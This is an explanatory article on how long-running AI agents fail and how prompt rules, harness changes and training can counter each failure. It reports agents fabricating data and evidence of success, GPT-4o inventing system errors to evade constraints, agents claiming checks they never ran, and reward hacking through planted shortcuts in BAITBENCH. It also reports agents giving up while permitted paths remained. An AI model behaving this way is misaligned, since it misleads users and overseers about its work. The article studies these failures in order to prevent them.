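# Prompt rules and targeted training against specific failures of long-running AI agents

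## Long agent sessions and the idea of fixing one failure at a time

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) that acts through tools. It can run a command, open a file, search the web or send a request to a server, and it reads the result before choosing its next action, without a person approving each step. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

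AI agents can be given long tasks. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 36 research and engineering tasks with time budgets of two to twelve hours. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a textbook on building such systems, Roitman (2026) expects a research agent to take 20 to 100 steps. Over that many steps, something is likely to break, and agents that get stuck tend to fail in a few recognisable ways. They make up the data or result they could not get (fabrication), keep acting without making progress (thrashing), or stop while the task can still be done (surrender). One response is to counter each failure separately, with an explicit rule or with training aimed at that behaviour.

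### How a session runs

The model only turns text into more text, and it keeps no memory from one call to the next. A program around it, called the harness, opens files, sends requests and keeps a record of earlier calls.

At each step, the harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools, the task, and the session history. The model replies with a tool call, which names a tool (such as a download command) and supplies its arguments (such as a web address). The harness runs the call, adds the result (the observation) to the history, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The session ends when the model submits a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on steps, time, or money. The complete record of actions and observations is called the trajectory.

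The history grows at every step, but the context window, which is the most text the model can take in at once, stays the same size. Roitman writes the constraint as a budget:

C ≥ S + M + T + H + R

C is the size of the window, S the system prompt, M any retrieved notes, T the tool descriptions, H the history and R the room left for the reply. H keeps growing, so in a long session the harness eventually has to shorten it. A common method is compaction, in which the harness replaces the older part of the history with a summary and keeps the recent part word for word. According to Roitman, the summary is a fifth to a tenth of the original length. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model writes the summary itself, keeping design decisions and unresolved bugs and dropping redundant tool output. It then continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently.

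Anthropic warns that compaction can drop a detail that looks dispensable when the model writes the summary but turns out to matter much later. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* distinguishes the session, a log that the harness only adds to, from the context window, which holds what the model can currently see. The log may therefore still contain a detail that the model can no longer see.

### A download that fails

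In a hypothetical task, an agent has to download a century of monthly temperature records from a weather archive, fit a straight-line trend, and report the warming in degrees per decade. A README file in the project folder gives the archive's address and, further down, the address of a mirror, a second server with the same files. The agent's request to the archive returns an error, but the mirror works. A competent agent would go back to the README, fetch the records from the mirror, fit the trend, and say in its report where the data came from.

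It could also write a file of 1,200 plausible monthly values, fit a line through them and report the slope as the station's trend. It could send the same request to the dead server fourteen times, or stop after the first error and declare the task impossible because the data are unavailable. The invented trend is the worst of these failures because it looks exactly like a successful result. The looping agent wastes time and money, and the agent that quits at least lets its user know that there is no result, even if it is wrong about why.

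Fourteen identical requests are plausible. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) describes models such as Gemini 3 Flash receiving an error and repeating the failed call in the very next step with the same arguments. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) lists both giving up and repeating one call among the failures of the agents it examined. Compaction could also help explain the repetition. If the agent read the README at step 3 and the download fails at step 60, the summary may have dropped the line about the mirror, leaving the model with only one address in its context.

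### Naming the failure, then countering it

Under this proposal, a developer first describes the unwanted behaviour precisely enough for a person or a program to recognise it in a trajectory, then writes a rule against it or trains the model to avoid it. The result is a narrow fix, aimed at that one failure rather than at the agent's general ability.

For prompts this is already ordinary advice. Anthropic recommends starting with a minimal system prompt, watching how the agent fails, and adding instructions for the failures that turn up. (The same guide advises against stuffing the prompt with every edge case anyone can think of.)

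Roitman applies the idea to training. His example is a research agent that searches the literature, runs experiments and writes a report, and he proposes a remedy for each of its common failures. If the agent keeps searching without progress, he prescribes a step budget and a penalty for repeating tool calls with the same arguments. If it spends twenty steps on one bug, he caps retries at three, after which it must try another approach. To deter invented papers and results, he has the trainer check citations against what the tools returned and penalise unverifiable claims. The trainer also compares reported numbers with the execution logs to catch faked experimental output. In the temperature case, that comparison would show that the agent had fitted a trend to records it never received from a server.

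A companion recipe for an office assistant subtracts 0.10 points for each repeated identical action and adds 0.08 for recovering from an error by retrying with corrected parameters. The looping agent's fourteen identical requests include thirteen repeats, so it would lose 1.3 points, more than the main reward's maximum of 1.0 for a flawless session.

All of this is design advice, not evidence. The chapter on the research agent includes a table in which report quality rises from 2.8 out of 5 for an untrained agent to 4.1 for a trained one, but Roitman labels those figures expected results, "based on similar agentic RL work" (RL is reinforcement learning). These forecasts don't show which of the penalties, if any, would improve the reports.

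In one entry in his list, Roitman warns that an agent may hand in an incomplete report to avoid the penalty for long sessions, so he adds a minimum score below which a report counts as a failure. The penalty is meant to correct one fault but may encourage another, which then needs its own correction.

Li and colleagues argue more broadly for fitting the training to the failure. A final score does not show where a session went wrong, so they separately score choosing a direction, turning it into something that runs, and responding to the results. Two of the models they evaluated, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had similar overall scores, but GPT-5.5 was better at producing working code and Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at handling feedback. Giving both models more of the same training would be a poor use of effort. They propose instead to design the training data, the rewards for intermediate steps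 and the order of the tasks around each model's weakness, with different priorities for different kinds of task.

That is sensible, but Li and colleagues did not train a model this way. Their categories are also coarser than the failures in the temperature case. An agent that sends one request fourteen times and an agent that quits after the first error are both, loosely speaking, bad at handling feedback, but the first has to learn to drop an approach sooner and the second has to learn to persist longer. Training on "feedback" in general could easily help one and harm the other, which is a reason to define failures more narrowly than they do.

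### Prompt, harness or weights

A developer can put a fix in the prompt, in the harness or in the model's weights, and the choice matters a good deal.

A prompt rule is a standing instruction, such as "if a download fails twice, look for another source" or "never report a value that did not come from a file or a tool". Anyone who can edit the prompt can add or delete one in a minute. But a rule takes up room in the context window and works only as far as the model follows it. Roitman also notes that many model interfaces silently cut input that is too long, which may remove the system prompt and the rule with it.

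A harness fix does not depend on the model following instructions. *ToolMATH* (2026), a benchmark for long chains of tool use, has a harness that stores every result under the tool's name and arguments. When the model repeats a call, the harness does not run the tool again. After several repeats, it ignores the call and tells the model to go on to the next step or give its answer. This works because a program can easily detect identical calls, whereas it is harder to check whether 1,200 temperatures came from a server or from the model. Repeating a call is also sometimes the right thing to do, since a server that is down now may be working again in a minute. The *ToolMATH* harness retries its own requests to a language model up to five times, with growing pauses, when they hit a temporary error.

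Harness fixes can also become unnecessary when the model changes. Anthropic's engineers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up its work too early as it approached what it took to be its context limit, so they added context resets. Anthropic describes a reset as clearing the context window and starting a fresh agent with a structured handover note, whereas compaction lets the same agent continue from a summary. Claude Opus 4.5 did not wrap up early in the same harness, and Anthropic calls the leftover resets "dead weight".

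The weights are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. A fix made there applies with every prompt and in every harness without a reminder, but for the same reason it is hard to remove. It also requires access to the weights, training examples or scored sessions, and a clear target, meaning the behaviour that training should make rarer or more common.

### Three ways of training

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest method. The developer collects trajectories in which the agent acted correctly and trains the model to make those actions more probable. For the temperature case, these would be sessions in which a download failed and the agent went to the README and found the mirror. Roitman first trains his research agent on 200 sessions by human experts and excludes the tool outputs from the training signal, so the model learns to write the calls and not the replies. This seems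 especially wise when fabrication is a concern, because training a model to write the server's replies would give it practice at making them up. The method's weakness is that the data contains only good conduct, so nothing in it marks the fourteenth request as bad.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, adds that contrast. It trains on preference pairs, each made up of a situation, two possible actions, and a label showing which is better. The situation might be the history up to the failed download, with opening the README as the preferred action and sending the same request again as the rejected one. Training raises the probability of the preferred action relative to the rejected one. It measures the change against a frozen copy of the original model, which discourages the new model from drifting far from the old. In basic DPO, the developer prepares the pairs beforehand and the agent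 runs no new sessions during training, so the model learns directly only about the situations in those pairs.

In reinforcement learning, the agent runs sessions and a scoring rule grades them. A penalty is a subtraction from the score. If the rule grades only the end result and the twentieth action ruins a session, the nineteen actions before it are penalised equally. Much of the appeal of a penalty for a specific behaviour is that it can target the step where that behaviour occurred.

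The version that comes up most often with agents is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The trainer runs the same task several times (four times, in Roitman's recipe for the research agent) and compares the sessions with one another. Each session gets an advantage, which is its score minus the average score of the group, divided by the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

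Training makes the actions in above-average sessions more likely and those in below-average sessions less likely. A limit on the size of each update and a penalty for moving away from a reference model keep the changes gradual.

Because the grading is relative, penalising one behaviour also changes how the others are graded. Suppose four runs of the temperature task go four different ways, and the trainer gives 1 point for a credible report, 0 for no report and −1 for a loop. The trainer then adds a check against the logs and scores invented data at −1 as well. This example applies GRPO's arithmetic to made-up scores.

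| Session | Score, report only | Advantage | Score with log check | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the mirror | 1 | +0.90 | 1 | +1.51 |
| Invents the records | 1 | +0.90 | −1 | −0.90 |
| Declares the task impossible | 0 | −0.30 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Repeats the request | −1 | −1.51 | −1 | −0.90 |

Without the log check, training encourages invented and real records equally. The check fixes this, but it also lowers the group average from 0.25 to −0.25, which moves the session that gave up from below average to above it. Training would then make quitting more likely, even though its score hasn't changed. The effect might be temporary, because as more sessions find the mirror, the average rises and quitting falls below it again. If the agent seldom finds the mirror, it could settle on quitting as the safe choice.

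Fewer invented records on the training tasks would not be enough to call such a fix a success. An evaluation would also need to test whether an agent that has learned to look for a mirror also looks for a workaround when a compiler fails, with other tools and in another harness, and to check what else about its behaviour changed during training.

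## Fabrication, thrashing and surrender: what each one is

Developers have to decide which sessions contain one of these failures before they can count the failures or train against them. The three bad sessions in the temperature example are easy to classify, but small changes would make them harder. The dead server might come back in a minute, the archive might lack four months out of a century, or the mirror might require a password. The right behaviour then looks a lot like the wrong one, and a developer who classifies sessions carelessly will suppress both.

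### Fabrication and honest error

Fabrication means presenting data, results, obstacles or evidence as real when the agent made them up. Suppose the archive works but temperatures for four months of 1943 are missing, and the agent interpolates each one from the same month in 1942 and 1944. If the agent explains this in its report, it is ordinary data handling, and a reader who dislikes the method can redo it. Describing the estimates as measurements is fabrication, even though the trend barely changes. A program that only compares the numbers with the server's replies would flag both cases, because the calculation is the same.

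The disclosure also has to reach the person who relies on the result. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 session records from three models by hand. In some of them, DeepSeek V3.1 was asked about a company that was not in the database and used the figures of a company with a similar name instead. The model often acknowledged the switch in its reasoning, but the task called for the answers in a file, and anyone who opened only the file would think the figures belonged to the right company.

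Granite 4 Small, a smaller IBM model, went further. When it failed to open data files with its database tool, it sometimes created new tables, added a couple of invented rows and answered from those. In another session it tried to run code that added 123.45 and 67.89, got a syntax error, and later wrote their sum, 191.34, into the answer file as a region's total. The two numbers look like placeholders because they run through the digits 1 to 9 in order, though Roig treats the total as a guess made after reading the data.

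An honest error is a false result for which the agent had some real basis. For example, an agent that mistakes Fahrenheit records for Celsius reports a trend 1.8 times too large, but every number in its report traces back to the server.

Some cases fall between fabrication and a bad estimate. Granite failed all 30 sessions Roig examined on a task that involved counting the customers in a file and averaging their ages. It read the file and wrote down an answer without running a calculation. On a harder task of the same kind, it gave 305,460 when the correct figure was 920,968. The data were real, so this is closer to a bad estimate than to an invented record. But the first task asked for the average at full precision, so any answer implied a calculation that the agent had not done. If it had also written "calculated from the file", that would have been fabrication.

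The definition of fabrication used here depends only on where a number came from and how the agent presented it, both of which an evaluator can check in a trajectory. It does not require an intention to deceive, because that would be hard to apply. Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, describes a project that gives models from several companies a computer each, internet access and an open-ended goal, such as raising money for charity. The project's staff searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent said it intended to fabricate something and then did. A count based on stated intentions would leave out the behavior of one of the models, OpenAI's o3, which habitually wrote plausible placeholder data when it could not find real data and later treated the placeholders as real. That habit did at least as much damage.

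### Thrashing and a sensible retry

Thrashing means continuing to act without making progress, either by repeating one approach or by trying to fix the wrong problem. Its narrowest form is the loop, in which the agent keeps making the same tool call with the same arguments and getting the same result.

An agent is thrashing when it keeps retrying with little or no reason to expect a different result. The number of requests alone doesn't settle this, because a dead server may recover. If an agent sends fourteen requests in fourteen consecutive steps, the server has had almost no time to change, so the agent is thrashing. Four requests spread over an hour, while the agent looks for another source in between, are a reasonable way to check whether the server has recovered.

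Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *ODYSSEYARENA*, build something like this test into their measure of looping. Their benchmark makes agents discover hidden rules by trial and error. In one task the agent has to switch on a set of lights, each of which responds only when certain other lights are on or off. Pressing a dead switch twice in a row is pointless because the rules never change during a session, but pressing it again after changing another light may work. The researchers therefore count a repeated action only if the agent repeats it immediately, in the same state, without progress. The loop ratio is the share of all actions that meet this condition, and models with higher ratios solved fewer tasks. (That is a correlation, and a model with no idea of the rules would both repeat itself and fail.)

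The temperature agent is in a harder position because repeating the exact same request is sometimes its only way to find out whether the server has recovered.

A loop detector that looks for exact repeats also misses a good deal of thrashing. In one of Roig's sessions, Granite was trying to create a folder, which it could have done in one step, but it left the final brace off the tool call. The harness rejected the call because it was not valid JSON, the required format. The agent made 19 attempts to recover. Some repeated the call unchanged, and others altered the escaping of characters, which was not the problem. Halfway through, it switched to a different tool and left the brace off again. The detector would catch the unchanged calls but miss the others, which also brought the agent no closer to creating the folder.

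Retrying sometimes worked. On another task, Granite recovered from a formatting error in two sessions by eventually correcting the fault described in the error message. In six other sessions, it failed to recover from a bad tool call.

### Surrender and a justified stop

Surrender means stopping, or declaring a task impossible, while a permitted way forward remains. In the case of the mirror with a password, if nobody gave the agent the password and the README lists no third source, the agent should stop and report that the archive is down and the mirror is locked. It might get further by guessing the password or using one it finds in somebody else's folder, but neither is permitted. If it can ask its user, it should.

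If the password were instead in the README, two lines below the mirror's address, an agent that stopped without reading that far would have surrendered, but its final message might be word for word the same as in the justified case. This makes surrender harder to detect automatically than looping or invented data, because a program would have to identify an action that the agent never took.

Roig could recognise this failure because he knew what was in the database. In one task, Granite had to find the revenue from a product category in one region. It retrieved a full description of the tables, wrote that a necessary table called "order_items" was missing, and saved an empty answer. The description included every table it needed. This happened in 4 of the 11 failed sessions he examined for that task.

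Surrender often results from an honest mistake. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks in the AI Village unable to list a product for sale because it kept misclicking. It concluded that it was trapped and published a plea for help. As far as anyone can tell, it sincerely believed this, but it was wrong. Tekofsky counts this among the cases of agents that gave up in despair. A remedy for this kind of surrender would have to make the agent test its belief that no way forward exists. An instruction to keep trying might only have led to more misclicks.

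### What agents do when a session is already failing

The best evidence on how often these behaviours occur comes from *Failure as a Process* (2026). Zhao, Li and colleagues, from University College London and Nanjing University, studied sessions on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. A test suite checks the machine's final state, and the agent gets no credit for intermediate steps.

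The study covered seven models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, in three harnesses. To compare them on the same tasks, it kept only the 89 tasks that had results for every combination of model and harness. This left 1,794 usable sessions, of which 1,184 failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, then two people read each failed session in full and decided the final labels.

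For each failure they marked three points in time:

- The decisive error is the mistake that determined the outcome, whether or not it was the first mistake. Its median position was step 7.
- Lock-in is the step after which the session never recovers. The median was about step 12.
- The first visible sign is the first observation that reveals the trouble, such as an error message. The median was about step 16.

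The median failed session lasted 27 steps, so the decisive error usually came early. Lock-in also followed the error sooner than the medians suggest. In at least half of the sessions, at most one step separated the two, though 239 sessions remained recoverable for more than ten steps.

In one example, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without printing anything, and the model assumed it had worked. The annotators placed lock-in at step 6. GPT-5 then wrote every page in the wrong folder and got its first error message at step 23, when it tried to save the work to the repository. Up to that point, it had made an honest mistake and kept working steadily, which doesn't count as fabrication, thrashing or surrender.

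In 57.9% of the failures, the agent had the information it needed to avoid the decisive error but ignored, forgot or misread it. The most common single cause, at 30.7%, was acting on an unchecked assumption. A fix for fabrication or looping would usually take effect after such a mistake, so it might make a failed session cheaper, or the agent more honest about it, without making the session succeed.

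Zhao and colleagues then classified each failed session by what the agent mostly did after lock-in. The last column below matches their categories to the definitions above.

| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed sessions | Share of wasted steps | Median steps remaining | Closest match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up | 18% | 4% | 2 | Surrender or a justified stop |
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 | Thrashing |
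| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 | Thrashing |
| Runs checks that cannot change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 | None of the three |
| Claims success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 | Fabrication |

Thrashing accounts for 39% of the failed sessions and 68% of the wasted steps. Most of it is repairing the wrong problem, which a detector for exact loops would mostly miss. The true share may be higher, because the dataset leaves out sessions that timed out or broke off, and a thrashing agent may well run out of time.

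Failed sessions differed from successful ones in how the agent reacted to mistakes. Mistakes were also common in the successful sessions, 71% of which contained at least one error from which the agent recovered. Error signals appeared in about the same proportion of successful and failed sessions (74% and 72%), but the agent responded to at least one of them before lock-in in 92% of the successes and only 37% of the failures. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps and failed ones 12, so Zhao and colleagues recommend capping recovery attempts. The cap would need to be generous, because a limit of five steps could cut off nearly half of the recoveries that worked.

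The 18% in the first row includes both surrenders and justified stops, and the published figures don't allow us to separate them. Annotators judge lock-in in hindsight, and it means only that they saw no later recovery. An agent that quits while the mirror is still working never recovers afterwards either, so quitting can itself set the lock-in point. Zhao and colleagues define lock-in carefully, but they are less careful in some of their conclusions, where they describe these sessions as having no path to success. In the website example, moving the finished pages into the repository looks possible even at step 23.

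An agent is also unlikely to notice lock-in as it happens. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening part of a session and asked whether lock-in had already occurred, 82% of its warnings were correct, but it caught fewer than three in ten cases. It hardly ever warned of lock-in beforehand.

The useless checks are harder to classify. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create a shared folder at a particular location. It used sudo, a program for running commands as administrator, and got an error saying that sudo was not found. The program wasn't installed, but Gemini concluded that it lacked permission. Its next command created the folder without sudo and then called sudo for something else. The second part of the command would run only if the first succeeded, so a second sudo error meant that the folder now existed. Gemini missed this, created another folder under its home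 directory, set the permissions there and checked them carefully. It had given up on the required location because of a restriction that didn't exist, but it kept working hard on everything else.

### Three responses to being stuck

The 15% in the table counts only sessions in which fabrication took up most of the remaining steps, but at least one fabricated claim of success appears in 26% of failed sessions. Of this fabrication, 84% began at or after lock-in, and the median starting point was the lock-in step. Zhao and colleagues conclude that fabrication is a response to unrecoverable failure, not a cause of it.

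The timing doesn't quite prove that. Suppose the temperature agent could still have found the mirror at step 20, but invented the records instead and never resumed the search. An annotator would see no recovery after step 20 and could reasonably place lock-in there. The fabrication would then coincide with lock-in because it ended the search. Either way, most fabrication starts when the agent is already in trouble, which is what matters for preventing it.

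Fabrication, thrashing and surrender therefore look like alternative responses to the same situation. The table supports this only indirectly, because it compares different sessions on different tasks and can't show that an agent that faked its results would otherwise have quit. Roig's records give more direct evidence, because they show one model, Granite, thrashing in some sessions and apparently fabricating in another when it faced much the same problem. On one data-analysis task, Granite repeatedly wrote code with the same kind of line-break error. In some sessions it kept submitting broken code until it reached the 20-round limit. In the session that ended with 191.34, it confirmed that Python worked by printing "Hello World", abandoned Python anyway, and wrote down the sum of its two placeholder-like numbers.

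Suppressing one of these responses may therefore lead to another, as in the GRPO example, where the log check made quitting more likely.

### Obstacles that the agent invents

An agent can also be right to stop but give a false reason for stopping. In the temperature case, the server might return an error with no explanation, and the agent might tell its user that the archive is closed for maintenance until Monday. If no other source exists, the agent is right to stop, but its claim about maintenance is a fabrication.

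*Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) calls a version of this constraint-evasive fabrication: an agent makes up an outside obstacle when no honest answer would satisfy all of its instructions. The paper distinguishes this from ordinary hallucination, in which a model says something false because it lacks the correct information. Here the agent could truthfully say that its rules prevent it from helping, but saying so would break another rule.

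They first noticed it in a test of a banking agent built on GPT-4o. The agent had to see a one-time password before it showed any billing information, and it had correctly refused several attempts to get around this. When the user threatened that its connection would die, it replied with what looked like a Python error message, then did so twice more, though no such errors had occurred. Once the user offered to continue with the password, the agent went back to normal.

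In the controlled experiments, a second model played an increasingly frustrated customer while a control program blocked the agent from opening the billing page. The researchers then ruled out the agent's honest responses one by one. They restricted what data it could share, removed the billing data, forbade it to drop its role as a bank employee, ruled out bank policy as an excuse and finally stopped it from retracting earlier statements.

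Over 360 turns at the mildest settings, GPT-4o used the honest ways out, with no recorded fabrication. With the data removed and the role enforced, it told the customer about an "audit restriction" and a delayed hand-off between two computer systems, though its prompt mentioned only that the records were loading. Eight longer sessions of 60 turns each were run at two of the stricter settings. Fabrication appeared in six of them, in 1 to 30 turns each.

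The researchers also supplied the true balance and payment date partway through a conversation. When they did this at turn 5, before the agent had fabricated anything, it used the data. After one fabricated turn, it acknowledged the data but kept claiming system problems. In the four trials where it had fabricated two or more times, it ignored the data. Rodríguez and colleagues suspect that each fabrication makes the next more likely, because using the true data would mean admitting to the earlier inventions.

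The idea is interesting, but it rests on six conversations, with one trial for each condition. At each setting, the later injections also came after more fabrication, so the length of the conversation could explain some of the difference. All the results come from one older model, and the researchers have not released their code or data.

The prompts also encouraged the behaviour. At the second and third steps up from the mildest setting, they allowed the agent to offer plausible explanations and hinted at this kind of evasion. The strictest prompts included fragments of error messages for it to complete. The researchers call the behaviour "spontaneous", which is too strong. But some of the 360 turns without fabrication already included the permission and the hint, so these were not sufficient alone. Removing the agent's honest options also seems to have mattered.

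The researchers repeated the test with agents in five divisions of the bank, and at the first setting that produced fabrication, only the compliance officer did not fabricate. Its formal manner allowed it to say truthfully that it was not authorised to comment. A developer who writes a rule against fabrication should therefore check that the other rules allow an honest answer. An agent that must always deliver a trend and must never admit to missing data cannot honestly report that a server is down.

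### Newer models

Most of these observations concern models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. The AI Village allows a rough comparison of older and newer models. Besides its placeholder data, o3 invented a phone, a budget and a contact list of 93 people. The other agents believed the list was real, and the group wasted more than eight hours on it. Tekofsky reports that GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, had not shown these failures, and that Gemini 3 Pro persisted through setbacks without the despair of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

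This is encouraging but weak evidence. The Village runs one copy of each model, each with its own accumulated memory, and the goals change every few weeks. Gemini 2.5 Pro had filled its memory with notes about broken buttons, which may have led it to attribute its next misclick to the system too. The better-behaved models date from the winter of 2025 and the observations end that December, so they also had much less time to go wrong.

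Gemini 3 Pro still thrashed. Xu and colleagues examined 47 failed sessions by its preview version and found "behaviour stagnation" in 13 of them (28%), where the agent kept repeating invalid actions after clear feedback that they did not work. A session could show several problems at once, and others were more common. In 38 sessions the agent settled on a poor strategy without testing alternatives, and in 27 it gathered the relevant information but failed to use it later. Only 2 sessions showed an inability to plan. Stopping the repeated actions would save some steps in those 13 sessions, but the agent would still have to work out what to try instead.

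## Prompt rules against named failures

A prompt rule is quick to add, but it changes only the context, not the model, so even a well-written rule can fail. The rule may have dropped out of the context by the time the agent needs it. The agent may not see that the rule applies, for instance because it forbids "fabricated data" and the agent regards its numbers as placeholders. Or the agent may see that the rule applies but follow another instruction or an old habit instead.

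### One rule for each failure

Rules of this kind are short. In Shepard and Albrecht's *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), a model wrote guidance for coding agents that included the line "Show actual test output, not fabricated summaries". Roitman's cap of three retries is a rule against thrashing. A developer can counter surrender with a persistence reminder, an instruction to keep working until the task is finished.

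For the temperature task, a developer might start with these three:

- Never report a value that did not come from a file or a tool.
- If a download fails twice, look for another source.
- Keep going until you have reported the trend.

All three would help when the archive is down and the mirror works. They misfire when the situation changes a little.

The rule against fabrication is both too strict and too loose. It could be read to forbid the agent from filling four missing months by interpolation, even if the report explains the method. It could also be read to permit a file of invented temperatures, because once the agent has saved the file, every value in it comes from a file. o3 habitually did roughly this in the AI Village. A better rule would be "use only temperatures downloaded from the archive or the mirror, label any estimate as an estimate, and if you cannot get the records, report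 that instead of a trend".

If the archive is only restarting and the mirror lacks the last five years, the retry cap makes the agent abandon a complete source for an incomplete one. The cap could also fail to take effect if the agent changes an irrelevant detail of its request each time and counts each failure as a new one. The developer could tell the agent to count failures by error message and to try the archive once more after checking the other sources.

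The persistence reminder is most harmful when the mirror needs a password that nobody gave the agent. The agent then has no permitted way to report a trend. It can disobey the reminder, or it can guess the password, repeat the request or make up the records. A safer rule would require the agent to reread the README and try every listed source before stopping, then report what it tried and what errors it got.

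The longer versions are better because they tell the agent what to do instead. But they are tailored to this task, and a developer whose agent both compiles code and books flights can't mention the README and the mirror in every rule. General rules leave more to the model's judgement, so developers need to test how well they work.

### How far one instruction moves an agent

The broadest measurement comes from *AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 86 everyday tasks such as planning a trip. It classifies an agent's behaviour along 23 axes, including when it searches the web and how it handles missing information. For two of Google's open models, Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 4 12B, the researchers found the rarest behaviour on each axis and added one system-prompt instruction asking for it. Another model labelled the resulting sessions without seeing the instruction.

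On average, the requested behaviour rose from 3.6% to 23.0% in the larger model and from 3.3% to 21.5% in the smaller one. The median gain per instruction was much lower, at 5.8 points in the larger model and 8.1 in the smaller. Two of the 23 instructions, one to wander off the user's request and one to decorate answers with emoji, accounted for 40% of the total gain in the larger model and 45% in the smaller.

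| Requested behaviour | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Discuss a loosely related topic instead of the request | 1.9% → 100.0% | 4.4% → 98.8% |
| Use emoji or ornaments throughout | 16.5% → 98.4% | 3.2% → 96.5% |
| Ask the user questions before and after the first answer | 6.3% → 52.7% | 6.1% → 61.6% |
| Claim to have checked the first result without showing the check | 2.2% → 46.5% | 1.3% → 8.9% |
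| Silently leave out whatever depends on missing information | 1.6% → 11.6% | 1.6% → 1.6% |
| Give a source beside each important claim | 4.1% → 6.6% | 3.2% → 8.5% |
| Use code mainly to test a finished answer | 0.4% → 1.2% | 0.6% → 1.9% |

An agent can follow a rule to add emoji in any answer, but it can follow a rule to test finished answers with code only after it has produced a candidate. It must then remember the rule, write a suitable test and act on the result. Most rules against fabrication, thrashing and surrender are similarly conditional, because they matter only once something has gone wrong. Song and colleagues counted every session, including those where the rule never had occasion to apply, so some of the low figures understate how well the models followed instructions.

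The row on claimed checks is a little worrying. The instruction asked for an internal check and a brief statement that it had been done, with no evidence, and the larger model complied almost half the time. A developer who tells an agent to "confirm that you verified the result" could easily get more confirmations without more verification.

The experiment made rare behaviours more common, so it doesn't directly measure how well rules prevent failures. A rule against fabrication is meant to make a behaviour rarer, which could be easier or harder.

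Song and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, but to make Gemma 4 12B behave more like Claude Opus 5, the model whose behaviour differed most from Gemma's. They trained one version on 258 Opus sessions with supervised fine-tuning, and another with DPO, where each Opus session was preferred to a Gemma session on the same task. On 17 new tasks, they measured similarity to Opus across all 23 axes, with 1 meaning identical behaviour. Similarity was 0.604 before training, 0.601 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.607 after DPO. Neither change was statistically significant.

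Each prompt asked for one behaviour, while the training tried to change the whole behavioural profile at once. The training was also light, with 27 model updates in the supervised version and 75 in the DPO version. The comparison therefore doesn't show that prompting works better than training. If anything, the result supports training on a narrower target, because imitating everything another agent does gave the model no particular habit to learn.

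### A rule against taking shortcuts

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) tested a prohibition directly in *BAITBENCH*. They asked seven agents to build predictive models that scored as high as possible on a public test set, and they planted a shortcut in each task. In one task, the training and test data describe the same entities, such as customers. An agent can look up a customer's earlier results instead of learning a pattern, so it scores extremely well on the test set but does much worse on new customers.

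This is reward hacking, which means raising a score without accomplishing what the score is supposed to measure. It is similar to fabrication because the score, though real, suggests a success the agent hasn't achieved.

Half of the runs had an extra rule in the prompt that warned against such shortcuts. Cheating fell from 60.2% of runs to 54.0%, a small but statistically significant improvement. The effect varied widely between models. GPT-5.4 improved most, from 62.2% to 37.8%, a drop of about two fifths, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 73.9% to 65.0%. Four models showed no significant change, and DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated more often with the rule (59.4%) than without it (51.1%). A developer who tests such a rule on only one model may therefore misjudge its effect on others.

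Prasad and colleagues had another model read the runs that both of their main judges had classified as cheating. Six of the seven agents showed awareness of the problem in 88% to 100% of these runs, for instance by naming the shortcut or questioning the method. The exception was Kimi K2.5, which showed none in 47% of its runs. Recognising the situation therefore wasn't the main difficulty for most of these agents. The prompt also told them to maximise the public score, and they usually put that instruction first.

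Two of the three tasks contain a real pattern, so an agent can obey the rule and still have a finding to report. The third is pure noise, so an honest agent would have to report that it found nothing. Agents cheated far less on this task, in 16.3% of runs across both prompt conditions. This rate may understate how often they misbehaved, because the judges didn't count reading the test answers as cheating unless the final solution exploited them. The two judges also disagreed most on this task.

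### Rules that agents write from past failures

A developer can derive rules for an agent from sessions that went wrong instead of guessing which ones it will need. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) automate this in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. Their agent looks up earlier sessions on similar tasks and decides how to use them. It can read the records directly, extract a routine from the successes, draw up a plan, or turn the failures into rules about what to avoid.

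They illustrate the last option with a simulated household in which the agent must heat an egg and put it on the dining table. In earlier sessions, it had tried to heat a tomato it wasn't holding, put a potato on the table before heating it, and searched the cupboards for the microwave. The resulting rules begin with "Do NOT", and each includes a correction. The agent must take the object before heating it, heat it before putting it down, and go straight to the microwave.

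That last rule is right only because the opening description of the room lists the microwave. If the description left it out, searching would be sensible. Wang and colleagues are concerned about rules like this, which suit the session they came from but are wrong elsewhere. Their agent therefore discards its guidance after each task, keeps only the records of what happened, and derives new guidance for the next task.

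They compared this with a version that stored the guidance for later use. Discarding was better in all four settings they tried:

| Model and benchmark | Success, guidance discarded | Success, guidance stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household tasks | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, online shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household tasks | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, online shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

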